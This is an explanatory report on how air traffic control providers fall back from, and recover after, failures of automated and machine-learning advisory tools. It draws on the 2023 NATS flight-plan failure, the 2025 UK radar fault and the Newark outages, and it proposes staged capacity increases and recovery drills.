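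The last valid plan may also be much older than the most recent one. Suppose engineers discover at 11:00 that someone installed a wrong table of aircraft types at 02:00. Every plan since then is suspect, so the last valid one is nine hours old. A fixed plan that staff drew up for a typical Monday is probably safer to use.

Falling back to a simpler calculation, as EUROCONTROL does when it returns to its standard climb table, keeps some of the tool's benefit. Engineers should keep the simpler calculation running all the time, so that they find out before an emergency if it has stopped working. A second copy of the same model is not a fallback for bad advice, because it will give the same answer.

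### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

There seems to be no public record of a machine-learning air traffic tool failing in service and being restored. CORDIS mentions measures of recovery in AI4REALNET's tests but gives no results. Outages of conventional systems are the best available evidence of how long falling back and restoring service take.

On 28 August 2023, a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris reached the NATS software that converts flight plans for controllers' systems. The software looks for the points where a route enters and leaves British airspace. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, explains that the software picked the wrong exit point because it confused two places on the route with the code DVL, Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The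 flight therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it.

The software shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup was on separate hardware but ran the same software, so it read the same plan and shut down too. Both copies were out of service within about 20 seconds.

NATS could fall back on stored flight data for the next four hours and on staff typing in flight plans by hand. Staff had seven terminals and could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with about 800 processed automatically in a busy hour. The stored data started to go out of date immediately, as flights changed routes and departure times. NATS told the CAA's panel that manual entry could keep up with the changes for only about two hours, so a bigger store would not have postponed restrictions. Some staff had assumed they could wait until nearly the end of the four hours.

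The engineers told the senior controller on duty 51 minutes after the failure. In the example sector, that would be too late for restrictions that take 40 minutes. The first limit, 360 flights an hour across the UK, began at 11:00, almost two and a half hours after the failure. NATS cut the limit to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00.

Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03. About three-quarters of planned flights operated. The transport secretary put cancellations at over 1,500, according to Airport Technology. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and its review panel put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure, so the fallback protected aircraft, but it was very disruptive and expensive for passengers and airlines.

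NATS argues, correctly, that the combination of route details behind the failure was extremely difficult to predict. It had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans the software had already processed. But the argument is a little generous, because testing could have found the fault without anyone predicting that combination. NATS had described how to handle repeated codes in a design document, and the supplier left that logic out of the program. A test of the written instruction could have revealed the omission.

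The shutdown also made the failure obvious, because the software could detect that a route with an exit before its entry was impossible. A learned model might have produced a normal-looking flight time from the same garbled route.

### Why a restart can restore the fault

NATS engineers restarted the software at 08:59 and later tried restarting the hardware. Neither worked, because the message system that supplies the software keeps each flight plan at the front of its queue until the software confirms that it has finished with that plan. Every reconnection therefore delivered the same faulty plan and caused another shutdown. Engineers had set up a separate queue to hold back new plans, but the faulty one was not in it.

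At 12:39, NATS called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which knew how the two systems interacted. By 12:58 the supplier had told NATS staff how to isolate the message, and the first test plans went through at 13:26. Normal processing resumed one hour and 48 minutes after the call. If NATS had called the supplier at 09:06, when it called its own on-call engineer, and recovery had taken the same time, the system would have been restored at 10:54, just before the first restrictions. That estimate is probably optimistic, because NATS staff had already ruled out several causes by 12:39.

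The on-call engineer was at home because it was a public holiday with no maintenance planned, and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. Yet it was one of the busiest days of the year for passengers. The CAA's panel recommended matching engineering cover to traffic, and NATS's investigators proposed clear criteria, such as elapsed time, for when to call a supplier. A provider that buys a machine-learning tool will depend even more on its supplier, since its engineers may be unable to correct the model.

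Restarting a learned tool has the same weakness, so engineers have to find out what changed before choosing a remedy:

- If the fault came with a new model, they can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback.
- If it came from a conversion table or airspace file, they have to roll back that file too. Restoring only the model leaves the fault in place.
- If the traffic changed, a rollback may make things worse, because the older model may know even less about the new conditions. The tool should stay off until engineers have restricted its use or retrained it.

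Before controllers see any advice, engineers should replay the data from just before the failure on an isolated copy of the restored version, then run stored cases with known answers. The written procedure should specify the order in which to restart the servers. In a 2023 incident, only one of the two servers held a database that both needed, so starting the other one first caused another failure.

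The tool could also set aside an input that has just made one copy fail, so that the backup never receives it. NATS defended its full shutdown by saying that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The supplier said that losing one message could corrupt later updates to the same flight, but agreed in hindsight that the backup should not have received the plan. A heading adviser could more easily leave out one aircraft, as long as the display clearly marks that aircraft as having no advice. It should stop if it has to leave out several.

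### The UK radar failure and the Newark outages of 2025

The second British failure was much shorter. On 30 July 2025, a radar-related fault at the Swanwick control centre affected most of England and Wales. In Newswav's *Air traffic control glitch was caused by radar problem* (2025), a NATS spokesperson says staff quickly switched to the backup and reduced traffic in the meantime. International Airport Review's *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years* reports that the fault lasted 20 minutes and that more than 150 flights were cancelled. NATS announced that engineers had restored the system at 16:25, 19 minutes after its first public statement.

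No official inquiry report on this outage appears to be public, so the underlying cause is unclear. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025) credits NATS's response with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption. The type of backup may also have mattered. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, including radar, but not for flight plans, according to the 2024 review.

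Controllers were still using the backup the next day. Running on a backup is a degraded mode, even if every screen looks normal, because a second fault would leave controllers without the tool. A supervisor whose heading adviser is running on its backup should therefore set the traffic limit as if the adviser could stop at any moment.

Controllers in Philadelphia direct aircraft near Newark airport using radar data processed by a computer in New York. On 28 April 2025, the controllers lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds. AIN's *DOT Watchdog To Probe Shift of Newark ATC Management* (2025) attributes the outage to a burnt copper wire. In Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025), an FAA official says that the backup data line "did not kick in like it was designed to do".

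It happened again at 3:55 a.m. on 9 May, also for about 90 seconds. That night the FAA installed a software update, and when the main line had another problem on 11 May, the radar stayed on, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online*. The FAA still slowed traffic briefly that day while staff confirmed that the backups were working (FAA, 2025). On 19 May, controllers lost their radio frequencies for two seconds.

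No manual procedure can replace both radar and radio. For those 90 seconds, the aircraft depended on their last clearances and their own collision-avoidance equipment. Mallard's loss-of-communication test prepares for this kind of failure. The calculation of unaided capacity assumes that controllers can still see and talk to aircraft, so it does not apply if one broken line cuts off both the adviser and the radar.

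| | UK flight plans, 2023 | UK radar, 2025 | Newark, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One plan that both copies of the software rejected | A radar-related fault, not explained further | A failed line and a backup that did not take over |
| Fallback | Stored data, manual entry, less traffic | Backup system, less traffic | Nothing immediate, then less traffic |
| Technical outage | 5 hours 55 minutes | About 20 minutes | About 90 seconds, twice |
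| Return of traffic | Restrictions ended 3 hours 36 minutes later | Began within minutes of the repair | Hourly limits for well over a year, partly for other reasons |
| Flights | Over 1,500 cancelled | Over 150 cancelled | Hundreds cancelled or delayed in two weeks |

The FAA's planned repairs included three new data connections, fibre-optic lines in place of copper, and a radar-processing hub in Philadelphia. Yet *Scrutiny of FAA intensifies after communications meltdown leads to nationwide grounding* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the main and backup lines there failed again in September 2026. Williams (2026), in *Outdated FAA systems blamed for flight disruptions*, attributes what is probably the same disruption to an equipment failure and a severed cable. Providers have to switch off the main line on a quiet night and see whether the backup takes over, because they can't rely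 on a diagram that shows two separate lines.

### Restoring capacity after the software works

A sector needs more than a working tool before it can take normal traffic. Controllers have to know which aircraft are coming, enough of them have to be rested, and the flow manager has to release delayed flights gradually.

#### Backlog

Suppose the provider has set the example sector's limit at 39 flights an hour, and the flow manager cuts it to 30 for two hours while 38 an hour are due to enter. If airlines cancel no flights, 16 are waiting at the end. Restoring the limit to 39 clears only one of them an hour while demand stays at 38. If demand falls to 30 in the evening, the backlog clears in less than two hours.

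A newly restored tool is more likely than usual to fail, so the limit should rise in stages, even though airlines will press for a higher one as soon as the tool is back. The first stage should be 36 flights an hour, so that a second failure adds no excess flights. The second stage is 39, where a failure would add two. If the limit went straight to 45, a failure would add six.

Cancelled flights also leave aircraft and crews in the wrong places, which no control centre can fix. After the 2023 failure, passengers waited for replacement flights for the rest of the week. The FAA lifted the US ground stop of 13 November 2026 the same evening, but officials expected airline schedules to take until the end of Sunday, two days later, to recover (Associated Press, *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog*, 2026). Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications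 failure* (2026) puts the cancellations at nearly 20,000. The FAA stopped installing the type of equipment behind the failure, which was sensible while other sites could still have the same problem.

#### Tired staff

Some NATS staff stayed after their shifts or came in on a day off in August 2023. NATS reasonably praises this, but a recovery plan that depends on staff volunteering for extra hours may leave tired people to handle the busiest part of the return to normal service. The supervisor should count rested, qualified controllers before each increase in traffic, and bring in a new team before releasing the backlog.

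At Newark, the shortage of controllers lasted far longer than the technical fault. PBS's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport* (2025) reports that several controllers went on trauma leave after the first outage, and the FAA said it could not replace them quickly. In May 2025, the FAA limited the airport to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour. It later extended the limits to October 2026, at a total of 72 flights an hour (FAA, 2025). Runway construction was one reason for the original limits, so the outages did not cause all of the lost capacity.

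The FAA had moved this work from Long Island to Philadelphia in 2024 because of staff shortages. *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* (Brodsky, 2026) describes a government audit that found Philadelphia's staffing nearly 50% below target. Communications outages there had increased by 28% since the move, but the auditors did not establish a clear link between the move and the 2025 radar losses. Even if the data lines had worked perfectly, the FAA would not have had enough controllers for normal traffic.

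#### Lost manual practice

The experiments on skill decay suggest that unaided capacity can fall unnoticed if controllers use the tool every day. If it drops from 36 flights an hour to 32, a failure at 44 flights an hour leaves an excess of eight flights instead of five. Even at the limit of 39 flights an hour, a failure would leave an excess of almost five, and controllers could absorb only two.

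The 2023 failure showed that a provider can have a manual fallback that it is mostly unable to use. NATS's other main centre, Prestwick, also had terminals, but its staff had trained only to make minor corrections, not to enter whole flight plans. NATS estimated that handling 80% of the automatic workload by hand would require about 200 more staff and lead to more errors. The CAA's panel agreed that this was not worthwhile. A provider in this position should treat reduced traffic as its real fallback and set its normal limits accordingly.

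Practice is more realistic for the heading adviser. Each controller could work one session a month without it, at a traffic level the supervisor knows to be safe. Simulator exercises could measure how much traffic each controller can handle without the adviser. The provider should base U on the weaker results, because it can't choose who will be on duty when the tool fails.

### Recovery drills

Britain held its first joint exercise for control centres, airlines and airports in February 2025 and plans one every year, according to the CAA. By December 2025, the CAA had closed 32 of the review's 34 recommendations or made them part of its regular work. One of the two still open is for NATS to keep as much airspace capacity as possible during a major disruption.

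A provider with a learned tool needs drills for faults that do not announce themselves, as well as for sudden stops:

| Drill | Hidden problem | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at the peak | The adviser stops with traffic at its limit | Aircraft stay apart, and the flow manager requests restrictions within five minutes |
| Quiet error | Headings are wrong for one aircraft type | Someone withdraws the tool, and controllers recheck its earlier headings |
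| Missing expert | The engineer who knows the tool is at home and cannot log in | Staff call the supplier within 30 minutes |
| Corrupted restoration | The backup contains the same bad data | No advice reaches controllers until engineers find a clean copy |
| Second failure | The tool stops again during the return | Traffic is still within unaided capacity |

The third drill is based on an incident in 2023, when NATS had trouble verifying the on-call engineer's login details. Providers are most likely to leave out the fourth drill, because a normal restoration test starts from a good backup.

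To test recovery from a backup, the trial team could swap two aircraft types in the conversion table, so that the adviser treats a slow climber as a fast one. The overnight backup copies the mistake. In the morning the adviser stops, and engineers restore that backup. The adviser starts normally, answers quickly and gives believable headings, so it would pass a check that only confirms the software is running. The engineers should find the error when they run stored cases for each aircraft type.

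Engineers have to find a clean copy of the data, which might be two days old. Restoring it removes the wrong table but also yesterday's change to a military area, so the adviser may send aircraft through closed airspace. Engineers have to reapply the legitimate changes one at a time and repeat the tests. The team could also leave a corrupted flight plan in the queue to test whether anyone checks it before reconnecting the tool.

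The drill should run on a simulator with no connection to live operations, because such a link contributed to EUROCONTROL's 2018 outage. Controllers, the supervisor and the flow manager should take part as well as the engineers, and the drill should be timed until simulated traffic is back to normal. If engineers keep the stored cases in the same backup as the conversion table, one mistake could corrupt both, so at least one copy of the cases should be kept where routine updates cannot change it.
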